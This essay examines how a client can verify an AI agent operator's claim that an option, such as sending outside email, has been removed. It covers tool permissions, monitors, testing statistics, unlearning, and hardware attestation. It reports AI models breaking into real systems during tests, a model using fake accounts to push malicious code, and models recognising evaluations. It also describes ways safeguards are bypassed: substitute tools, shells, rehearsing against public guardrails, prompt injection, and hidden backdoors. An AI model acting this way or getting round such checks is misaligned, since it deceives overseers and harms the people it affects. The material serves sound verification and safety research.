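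Others draw more hopeful lessons from the same history. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. They advise AI researchers not to plan only for the worst case, and to prepare the technical work now even if an agreement seems remote. There is a good precedent for starting early. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted many of them. Daley cites the same group but doubts that there will be 20 years to prepare for AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also concludes that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

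Panda and McKeon also warn that definitions and mechanics are "really annoying (and critical)". The INF Treaty had to specify where to cut each kind of launcher. A commitment like "Our agent cannot send email outside your company" needs similar detail, such as whether a calendar invitation to a supplier counts as email, and whether the agent may write to a colleague whose account forwards everything to a private address.

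## What is removed when an AI agent loses an option?

The claim "Our agent cannot send email outside your company" needs careful definitions of both "cannot" and "email". An AI agent consists of a model, the software that carries out its commands, its tools, its memory, the machine it runs on, and its credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access to other services). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail, argues that an assessment often has to cover this whole system. An operator can block an action at several points in the system, and the meaning of "cannot" depends on which point the operator chooses.

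### Five places to remove an option

An operator that wanted to make the email claim true could look to any of these:

| Where the option is missing | What would stop an outside email | Who could bring the option back |
|---|---|---|
| The model's skills | The model doesn't know how to write and send one | The model's developer, or anyone who teaches it how |
| The model's training | The model declines to send one | The developer, or someone who persuades the model |
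| Tools and permissions | No tool sends email, or the email tool rejects outside addresses | The operator |
| The machine and network | No connection leads from the agent's machine to an outside mail server | Whoever runs the machine and network, often the operator |
| The other end | The client's mail server refuses to pass the agent's messages on to outsiders | The client |

A claim that an AI agent cannot send email can't rest on a lack of skill, because any current model can write an email. Lack of skill is a more realistic basis for claims about difficult tasks, but a missing skill can return without anyone intending it, for example when the operator switches to a newer model. The evidence would be a record of the model trying and failing, but models can also fail tests for other reasons.

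An AI agent that has been trained to decline an action, or told not to take it in the operator's written instructions, is still able to take it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months in which the company's security testers tried to misuse various AI agents. The protection they met most often was an instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first, and they routinely got past both. A verifier can measure how often a model declines, but only for requests that someone thought to try.

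Withholding a tool is more reliable. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets its operator deny a whole tool or only certain uses of it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model never sees a tool that is denied entirely. The surrounding program enforces both kinds of rule, so persuading the model can't override them. But the operator can change the rules while the agent is working, and the change takes effect from the next tool call. The operator could show a client the agent's settings, but the client would also need proof that the agent was running with them.

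A limit on the machine or network applies no matter which tool the model uses. NVIDIA's testers recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those the task requires. A verifier could read the network's rules, or try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine. The operator can easily lift these limits, and they sometimes fail to start. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, but Anthropic notes that if the sandbox is missing, Claude Code stops only if the operator has configured it to.

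Network limits may not be enough for the email claim, because the agent needs to reach the client's mail server, which normally forwards messages to outside recipients. The client can prevent this by giving the agent an account that can only send internally. The operator cannot undo that restriction, and the client can verify it in its own settings. However, the client's server cannot block messages that leave the operator's machine by another route.

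Withholding a tool restricts the model but not the operator, much as the locks on Schelling's trucks restricted only the driver. At the University of Vermont, a central rule can deny Claude Code access to certain files. Users lose that option because they cannot override it, but the administrators who set the rule can still restore access.

The timing of an inspection matters too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes "just-in-time" access, in which an agent receives a credential for one task and loses it when the task ends. This is good security practice because it leaves no permanent credential to steal. But a verifier who inspects the agent between tasks will find no credential, even if the agent receives one every morning.

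### Removing a resource

Taking away a tool usually takes away more than one action. In Deng and Conitzer's first model of disarmament, players gave up individual actions. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) revised that model because, in practice, a player usually gives up a resource, such as a particular weapon, and loses every strategy that uses it.

A strategy in the new model is a choice of which resources to use. A player with two resources, *x* and *y*, has four strategies: use neither, only *x*, only *y*, or both. Giving up *x* removes the two that use *x*. A player with ten resources has 1,024 strategies and loses 512 by giving up one resource. The strategy of using no resources always remains.

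In Deng and Conitzer's example, each player has both resources, with these effects:

| Resource | Effect on the player who uses it | Effect on the other player |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | +1 | −2 |
| *y* | 0 | −2 |

The effects add up. Each player gains 1 by using *x* whatever the other does, so both use it. Each then loses 2 from the other's use of *x* and ends up with −1. Both might also use *y*, which gains its user nothing and would leave each with −3. If both gave up everything, each would get 0.

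They can get there in three turns. Row gives up *x* but keeps *y*, then Column gives up both of its resources, and finally Row gives up *y*. As in the first model, the plan can hold only if the player about to move can never guarantee itself more than it will get at the end, which here is 0:

| Player to move | Row has | Column has | The player to move can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | *x*, *y* | *x*, *y* | 1 − 4 = −3 |
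| Column | *y* | *x*, *y* | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Row | *y* | nothing | 0 |

Column is the player with a reason to cheat. By Column's turn, Row has already given up *x*, and Column could keep its own *x* and use it to gain 1. But Row could then use *y*, which would reduce Column's payoff by 2 and leave it with −1 instead of 0. Row could carry out this threat without harming itself, unlike some of the threats in the first model. Deng and Conitzer also give a stricter test that counts only threats that don't harm the player carrying them out, and this plan passes it.

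The plan depends on the order of removal. If Row gave up *x* and *y* together, Column could keep *x* and be sure of 1. It might seem natural for both players to scrap *y* first, since nobody profits from using it. But then only *x* would be left on each side, and whoever gave it up first would hand the other a guaranteed 1. Somebody has to hold on to *y* until the other side's *x* is gone, much as the players in the earlier example needed to keep Painful. (With *x* alone, the players could still get close to 0 each by taking turns to cut their holdings in half.)

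Tools and permissions are resources in this sense. If an operator removes an agent's email tool, the agent loses every plan that involves sending an email, even a harmless reminder to the client's own staff. To rule out fewer plans, the operator has to remove a narrower resource, such as permission to write to outside addresses. Similarly, an agent with read-only access to a database can still consult records without being able to change them. The order of removal may also matter when two rival operators take turns disarming their agents. Each might want to keep some easy way to retaliate until the end, such as the right to cut the other's agent off from its own services.

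The comparison is limited in one important respect, because Deng and Conitzer assume that the effects of different resources add up, whereas the effects of an agent's tools depend on how it combines them. For example, an agent can leak confidential files only if it can both read them and send their contents to others, so an operator can prevent the leak by removing either ability. Deng and Conitzer leave interactions between resources to future research, along with removals that the other player cannot see clearly and players who later rearm. All three can arise in an operator's claim about its agent.

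### When another tool does the same job

Removing a resource rules out the strategies that use it, but the agent may be able to reach the same result another way. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a tool made for Google Drive, a web browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code, together with an access key. If an operator removed only the Google Drive tool, access would be less convenient, but ChatGPT could still reach the files by the other two methods.

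General-purpose tools, such as browsers and tools that run code, are useful because nobody has to foresee what the agent will do with them. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools. About 14% were on servers that give access to open-ended environments such as the web or a whole computer, but these tools accounted for 45% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use and overrepresent software developers, but they suggest that many agents have a tool that could substitute for several others.

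Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, examined whether a commercial coding agent could substitute one tool for another in a single session. The agent listed its 143 tools and sorted them by ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a person. One tool was a shell, a command line through which the agent could run almost any program. For each effect, Takashita asked whether it would still be possible if the operator removed every tool that produced it except the shell. Five of the ten would be, including writing files and reaching the network.

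The other five, which included contacting a person and publishing something, would not be possible because the shell lacked the necessary credentials. The agent could have produced them too if somebody had left a password where the shell could read it, and NVIDIA's testers often found passwords and keys exposed in this way. Takashita's inventory covers one session, and the agent classified its tools from their descriptions, so the split of five and five can't be generalized to other agents. But it does show that a list of removed tools can be a poor guide to what an agent can still do.

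Removing the shell would not have been enough either. Nine of the ten effects would have remained possible through other tools.

Anthropic's documentation warns that denying Claude Code its web-fetching tool does not cut off web access if it still has a shell. Blocking particular commands within the shell is also unreliable, because a rule matches the text that the agent usually writes, and the agent could start the same program with different text. For a firm limit, the documentation recommends a sandbox, which doesn't depend on how the agent phrases a command.

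An operator's claim should name an outcome as well as the tools it has removed. "Our agent has no email tool" is easy to check, but it would also be true of an agent that could send email from a command line or through a web page. "No message from our agent can reach anyone outside your company" is much closer to what the client wants to know, but it is harder to verify, because any route to an outsider would make it false. The operator can help by listing every route it knows of and how it closed each one, so the verifier can look for routes missing from the list.

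Software can do some of this work. Takashita planted eight forbidden routes in a trading program, such as a path from its chat feature to the function that places orders. A simple check for forbidden names in the code found two. A program that traced which functions could reach which others, directly or through intermediate steps, found all eight. On its first run on a different application, though, it found only three of the eleven features that could reach a sensitive function, because that application used forms of code the tracer had not encountered before. An agent with a shell is even harder to trace because it can write new code after the check.

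### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Instead of removing a tool, an operator can add a monitor, a program that watches the agent and stops any step that would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where any breach occurs at a definite step. This is because the monitor has information only about what the system has done so far in the current run, not about what it will do later or would have done in different circumstances.

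One of Schneider's examples is the rule "Never send a message after reading a file." The monitor only has to record whether the system has read a file and, if it has, block the next attempt to send a message. The rule "Never send email to an address outside the company" is simpler still, because the monitor can check each email on its own.

A monitor cannot make a system act. After a customer pays, for example, a monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing. Disarmament has the same limit, since Deng and Conitzer's players can always choose to use no resources. An operator could use monitoring or disarmament to support a claim that its agent will not email outsiders, but not a claim that it will answer every supplier within a day.

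Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies Schneider's approach to an agent that handles email and payments. A monitor can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient exactly, by keeping a running total. It can also enforce a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws permission. A rule against sending personal information to anyone not on an approved list is harder to enforce. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether a text contains personal information takes judgment, and any judge, human or automated, will make mistakes. For a judge of a given quality, catching more violations eventually means blocking more harmless emails. An operator can therefore make a firmer claim about where its agent's emails go than about what they contain.

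"Reveals nothing about the secret" is harder in a different way, because even a perfect judge of each message would not be enough. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant that arranges meetings and may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Tuesday when Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true and look harmless, but someone who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from the day offered.

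The leak lies in the difference between the two runs, so a monitor can't single out a step in either one. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no leaks of this kind, because any run it flagged could also have come from an assistant that always offers that day. In their tests, nine language models approved nearly all of the assistant's actions when judging them one at a time, but noticed the problem when they saw both runs together.

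An operator could avoid such leaks with a stricter rule, such as forbidding the assistant to send anything once it has read the reasons for appointments, but this would also block harmless offers. Stopping the assistant midway doesn't solve the problem because, as *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) explains, an observer may learn something from the fact that it stopped. A better solution is to show the assistant only which times are free. It then doesn't know the reasons, so the operator doesn't need a monitor to keep it from revealing them.

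This limits what an operator should claim about outcomes. A claim that no message from its agent can reach an outside address describes an event that a monitor could catch. An operator that cannot keep the secret from the agent should be wary of promising that outsiders can learn nothing from the agent's behaviour, because that promise does not describe such an event.

A monitor can also stop only the actions it controls. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor could block an agent's email to an outsider, but if the agent wrote to an employee who then forwarded the message from a private account, the monitor could at best record the forwarding.

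### When the operator is mistaken

Even when a rule is enforceable, someone has to define what the monitor counts as sending a message. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule has to cover all of them. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most organisations in 2026 do not know what their AI systems can access.

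AI developers can make this mistake too. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that a misconfiguration gave its models internet access during security tests that were supposed to be offline, and that the models broke into real outside systems. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the company that ran the test environment knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records.

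The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but the models could in fact reach the internet. An operator could make the same honest mistake in telling a client that its agent cannot email outsiders. Before making that claim, the operator could at least try to email an outside address from the agent's machine, using every tool and credential the agent has.

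## Can testing show that an option is gone?

A verifier can test an operator's claim that an agent cannot send outside email by trying to send one through the agent. If a message gets out, the claim is false. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the verifier may have tried the wrong tool or worded the request badly.

How strongly failed attempts show that an option is gone depends on where the operator removed it. If the network blocks all connections to outside mail servers, a few failed attempts are good evidence, because the same block would stop the next one. If the option is missing only because the model declines to use it, the result can vary from one attempt to the next, so the verifier needs many attempts.

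### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose the verifier gives the agent 10,000 tasks in which it might be tempted to email an outsider, and it never does. If the agent's true breach rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean run becomes less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives approximately

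*p* = 3/*n*

After 10,000 trials without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is 0.03%. An operator that runs a million tasks a day could therefore have up to 300 breaches a day and still pass the test. To lower the bound to one breach a day, the verifier would need three million trials without a breach.

The client wants to know how likely it is that the option is gone, which depends partly on what it believed before the test. Suppose it gave the operator's claim even odds, and an agent that still had the option would use it on average once in 10,000 tasks. Such an agent would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trials without using it, so a clean result would raise the client's confidence only from 50% to 73%. Reaching the 95% that the client needed before handing over its files would take about 29,400 clean trials, or about 2.9 million if the agent would use the option only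 once in a million tasks.

These figures assume that the tester notices every breach. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three incidents. The automated search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August 2026 and found a fourth incident in them, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Counting each incident once, three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 runs would contain no incidents 81% of the time.

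### Why trials are not samples of later use

The 3/*n* formula assumes that trials are drawn independently from the situations the agent will meet in use, but they rarely are. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios, each repeated 200 times. The repetitions show how reliably the agent handles those 50 scenarios. But if certain situations cause a breach every time, the verifier has drawn only 50 samples, and up to 6% of situations could do so.

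Testers also write their scenarios in advance, and clients do things the testers didn't think of. A supplier might have an address that looks internal, or an employee might ask the agent to "loop in" a consultant. Outsiders who want the files are a harder problem because they will look for the request most likely to work. A low breach rate on ordinary requests sets no upper limit on how often theirs will succeed.

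### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A verifier can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to a breach. A single trial usually can't distinguish a request that the model declines 9,999 times in 10,000 from one that it always declines. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguished them by estimating the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour.

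They found that the riskiest request in a batch becomes riskier in a fairly regular way as the batch grows. Write that request's probability of success as 10 to the power −*s*. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, *s* shrinks by about the same factor. Here is how a forecast works with invented numbers, where the factor is 2/3:

| Number of requests | *s* | Chance that the riskiest one succeeds | |
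|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, 100,000 requests will include one that works about once in 60 tries.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small batches of requests to forecast the results of large ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the results of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases,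 while a simpler method did so in 72%.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to an operator's situation. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those an operator gives a model, such as to assist with sales or medicine. For each set, they measured how likely the model was to pick a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, for example one that increased its own power or avoided a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest such probability were off by about five percentage points on average. They acknowledge that picking an answer is not the same as taking an action.

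The method has limits that matter to a verifier. Most of the experiments used probabilities computed directly from the model, which operators don't always reveal, so an outsider may have to estimate them by asking the same question hundreds of times. Jones and colleagues also never forecast beyond a thousand times the size of their test. After a 1,000-task test, an operator running a million tasks a day would reach that limit on the first day. They kept the kind of request the same throughout, so their results don't cover clients who use the agent in new ways or outsiders who adapt to it.

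A forecast is most useful for catching false claims that an agent cannot do something. If the agent has even a small measurable chance of sending an outside email, it can still send one, and the operator has reduced the risk without removing the option.

### Removing a skill from the model

An operator might claim that the model lacks specialised knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Developers can filter that knowledge out of the training data or try to remove it after training, which they call unlearning.

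Filtering has worked quite well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch without documents on dangerous biology. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Filtering did not make them worse at unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained them on the missing material. The protection lasted through as much as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it, more than ten times as long as protections added after training. However, the models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so an agent with a web browser might look up what had been filtered out.

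Unlearning is less dependable. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few steps of further training can reverse it. Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one made the unlearning much harder to reverse, because the fresh model copied the behaviour without inheriting the hidden skill. A variant of this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power that retraining needed. The tests used synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, so it isn't clear how well the method works on knowledge that is spread across many subjects.

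A low score on a test of the removed subject can't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or only stopped displaying it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a better measure. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about other removed facts that the models could not have worked out from those. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the "removed" facts must still have been in their weights.

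An outsider can run this kind of test only if the developer allows further training of the model, and many don't. Even then, failing to revive the skill does not rule out that another attempt would succeed. An inspector also cannot confirm from the finished model that the developer filtered the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that different training data can produce exactly the same parameters. A developer can at most prove that it followed a certain procedure, so the auditor has to check the training itself, much as missile inspectors had to be present when the missiles were destroyed.

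### Behaviour that tests don't bring out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test of its answers will find. Most operators use models that somebody else trained, so an honest operator could pass on such behaviour without knowing it. Fujimoto and Benz noted that examining the model's internal workings might help in some cases, though not yet conclusively.

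Models can also behave differently in tests because they recognise the test, even when nobody planned it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

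During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagreed in October 2026 about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Repeating the test can't settle this, since both explanations predict good behaviour in tests. Their predictions differ only for how the models would behave if they thought nobody was testing them.

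A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the security incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. A test may therefore overestimate how badly a model would behave in real use, as well as underestimate it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among its limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. It added that Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour, so more could remain undetected.

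When a model is asked to try a restricted action and fails, the action may be blocked, or the model may have chosen not to take it. Whether the model can recognize a test matters much less when the restriction lies outside the model, because the verifier can then try the action itself.

### What an outside evaluator could conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. This claim is much broader than one about email. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

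The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their judgment therefore relied more on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe than on their being unwilling to, and that inability came from a lack of skill that the next model may not share.

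The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and after seeing them the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

An evaluator with more access can't always share more evidence. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company, for which it had much greater access. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations,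 so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. A client that relies on an auditor's report about an agent may be in the same position.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Companies also seldom make claims precise enough to refute. This seems right about broad safety claims, but the email claim is precise enough that a single message could refute it.

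### Testing one agent and deploying another

Even from a thorough test, the client learns little if the operator later runs a different model. The operator might switch to a cheaper model just to save money, without hiding anything dangerous.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined whether customers could detect such a switch. They tried comparing the answers statistically, checking benchmark scores, and looking at the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Methods that used only the text of the answers had trouble detecting subtle switches, such as a switch to a compressed version of the same model or one made for only some requests. The probabilities were better evidence, but providers often don't disclose them.

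Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also concludes that output alone does not reliably show which model produced it. It proposes a cryptographic remedy, in which the provider commits to a particular model in advance and then supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced a given answer. The overhead is still high, at 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving one answer in a hundred, chosen at random, would therefore add very roughly 70–95% to the cost of running the model.

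Verifying which model an operator runs does not show that the agent is unable to send outside email. The operator could pass the verifier's test and then restore the outside email tool while still using the promised model. Comparing answers to ordinary questions would probably not reveal the restored tool.

The verifier can make such cheating harder by testing without warning through a client's ordinary account, so that the operator can't tell which tasks are tests. But if the operator sends only one task in a hundred to an unrestricted agent, the verifier needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of reaching that agent at least once, and it would still have to notice that the agent was behaving differently. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware that can attest to which model it is running, though for an agent the attestation would also have to cover its tools.

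## Can an operator prove what its agent is running?

An operator can show a client its agent's settings or source code, but the machine may be running something else. Computers with a trusted execution environment can produce evidence that is much harder for their owner to fake. This environment is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the owner from reading or altering its contents. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This protects code and data even if somebody has taken over the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed such hardware, and the large cloud companies rent it out.

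### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a signed statement from this hardware about which code it is running. Suppose an operator writes a mail filter that rejects any message addressed outside the client's company, and publishes the source code. The client can then check that the filter is in use:

1. The operator loads the filter into the trusted execution environment.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the code, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the code gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write another program with the same one.
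3. The client sends a request. The program prepares its reply and asks the hardware for an attestation, which contains the hash of the code and a hash of the request and reply. The hardware signs it with a secret key that the operator cannot extract.
4. The client checks the signature against the hardware company's published key. A valid signature shows that genuine hardware produced the attestation and that nobody has altered it.
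5. The client builds the program from the published source code, computes its hash, and compares this with the hash in the attestation. It also checks the hash of the request and reply.

If everything matches, the client knows which program produced the reply. Because the attestation includes the request, the operator can't reuse an old one. Step 5 works only if the client can build exactly the same program, so the operator has to publish its build instructions along with the code.

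Attestation can also control which program can read a secret. The program creates a pair of keys inside the protected area and includes the public key in its attestation. After checking the attestation, the client can encrypt its files with that key, and only the attested program can decrypt them. For the email claim, this may be more useful than attesting any single reply, because the operator's other programs can't read the files unless the attested program passes them on.

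### A public wrapper around a private agent

Operators often regard an agent's instructions as trade secrets and don't want to publish them. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which only a wrapper around the agent is public. The wrapper contains a guardrail, which checks what the agent receives and does. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so every input, output and tool call passes through the guardrail.

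Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in Amazon's trusted execution environment, Nitro Enclaves. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and tells the bot to attest its answer. The bot advises against it and supplies an attestation. In this version, the attestation covers the bot's answer but not the user's question.

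The researchers also simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so this confirms only that the system was put together correctly. A capable cheater would leave the measured parts alone and look for a way around them.

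The protection made each step 25–38% slower:

| Step | Protected | Unprotected | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Reply, in the safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Reply, in the fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

The times varied widely from one reply to the next, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second more, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The protected version also needed a larger rented machine, because the whole system, including its own copy of Linux, has to fit in memory. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, while one that could run the agent unprotected cost $0.0104. The larger machine was about 18.5 times as expensive, but still only about $138 a month.

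### Why this is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn operators not to advertise the system as proof of safety, since a guardrail can run exactly as published and still make mistakes. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones.

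Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest operator need not rely on chance to get past it. The operator can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that gets through, then deploy an agent that uses that wording, and every attestation will still be valid. The private agent might also attack the wrapper from within if a flaw lets it run commands inside the protected area. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text, such as prompts, that the computer cannot execute.

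An attestation is therefore direct evidence for only one of three claims that a client might care about:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Applied to email |
|---|---|---|
| This code ran | A valid attestation | The published filter handled this message |
| This code blocks the action | An examination of the code | The filter rejects every outside address |
| The action is impossible | An examination of every other route | The agent has no way to email an outsider |

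When the rule is simple, reading the code can settle whether it blocks the action. A filter that compares each recipient's address with the client's own domain takes only a few lines, which a competent programmer can read. Nobody can read Llama Guard's parameters in the same way, so even with an attestation that it ran, the client still has to accept some rate of error. Attestation is most useful when the attested code enforces a rule that somebody can check completely.

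Even with a perfect filter, the wrapper would still have to close other routes, such as a web form that sends mail. The prototype was not built to keep a client's files completely private. It calls an outside company's model, GPT-5.1, so whatever the agent reads may go to that company. It may also call other outside services, such as web search. The published code specifies these calls, so a client can see them and decide whether to accept them.

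Jin and colleagues also don't try to hide the conversation from the operator. An operator could copy a confidential file out of the chat and email it from another computer while every attestation remained valid. The claim "Our agent cannot send email outside your company" would still be true, even though the client's file had leaked. To prevent this, the client would have to encrypt the file so that only a program that hides it from the operator could decrypt it.

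### Attesting the model, tools and prompt

A wrapper does not check the agent inside it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose checks on the agent itself, for organisations whose agents deal with one another. Each organisation gives its agent an identity token that records its approved model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). With each request, the agent sends a signed report of what it is running now, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

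They tested the idea on simulated attacks, generally with 75 trials of each. Without the check, nothing stopped an attacker who secretly swapped the model, because the substitute did its job normally. With the check, every trial ended in a refusal. The checks also stopped every attempt to replace a tool or rewrite the prompt. Without them, the models refused to follow the rewritten prompt only 27% of the time.

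About half of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, failed with or without attestation. A malicious email leaves the model, tools and prompt as the operator approved them, so a comparison finds nothing wrong. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue more generally in *AI Identity* that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. A client could therefore benefit more from a short attested list of tools that excludes email and the shell than from proof that the operator is running the promised model.

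These results come from a simulation in which the organisations ran in a single process on one computer. The attestation checks were simple comparisons without signed reports and covered only one tool, which the software recognised by name. Nguyen and Husain have also released a package that does use signed reports, but the computer running the agent produces them, so the package cannot detect a false report if that computer is compromised. In the email case, the computer belongs to the operator, which also decides which configuration counts as approved, so the client would still have to trust the operator.

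Hardware could supply the missing independence. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's software, its model and its outside applications into separate virtual machines, each with its own attestation. The companies that supply these parts don't have to trust one another, because each sends its secrets only after checking that the right program will receive them. The design is for phones and other devices that belong to the user. It slowed the agent by less than 5.15%, but the test used a prototype because no chips with the necessary Arm design were on sale.

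This arrangement could suit the email claim, since an operator could put the mail tool in a separate machine and let the client study that small program closely. The client would also have to check whether the other machines could send data out. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, each machine opens a network connection to the company that supplied it.

### Attesting what the agent does

Another approach is to record the agent's behaviour and compare it with declared limits. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, developed such a system, AEGIS, for shared supercomputers. They were worried about an agent that has valid credentials and approved software but follows an attacker's instructions, because identity checks would not detect the problem.

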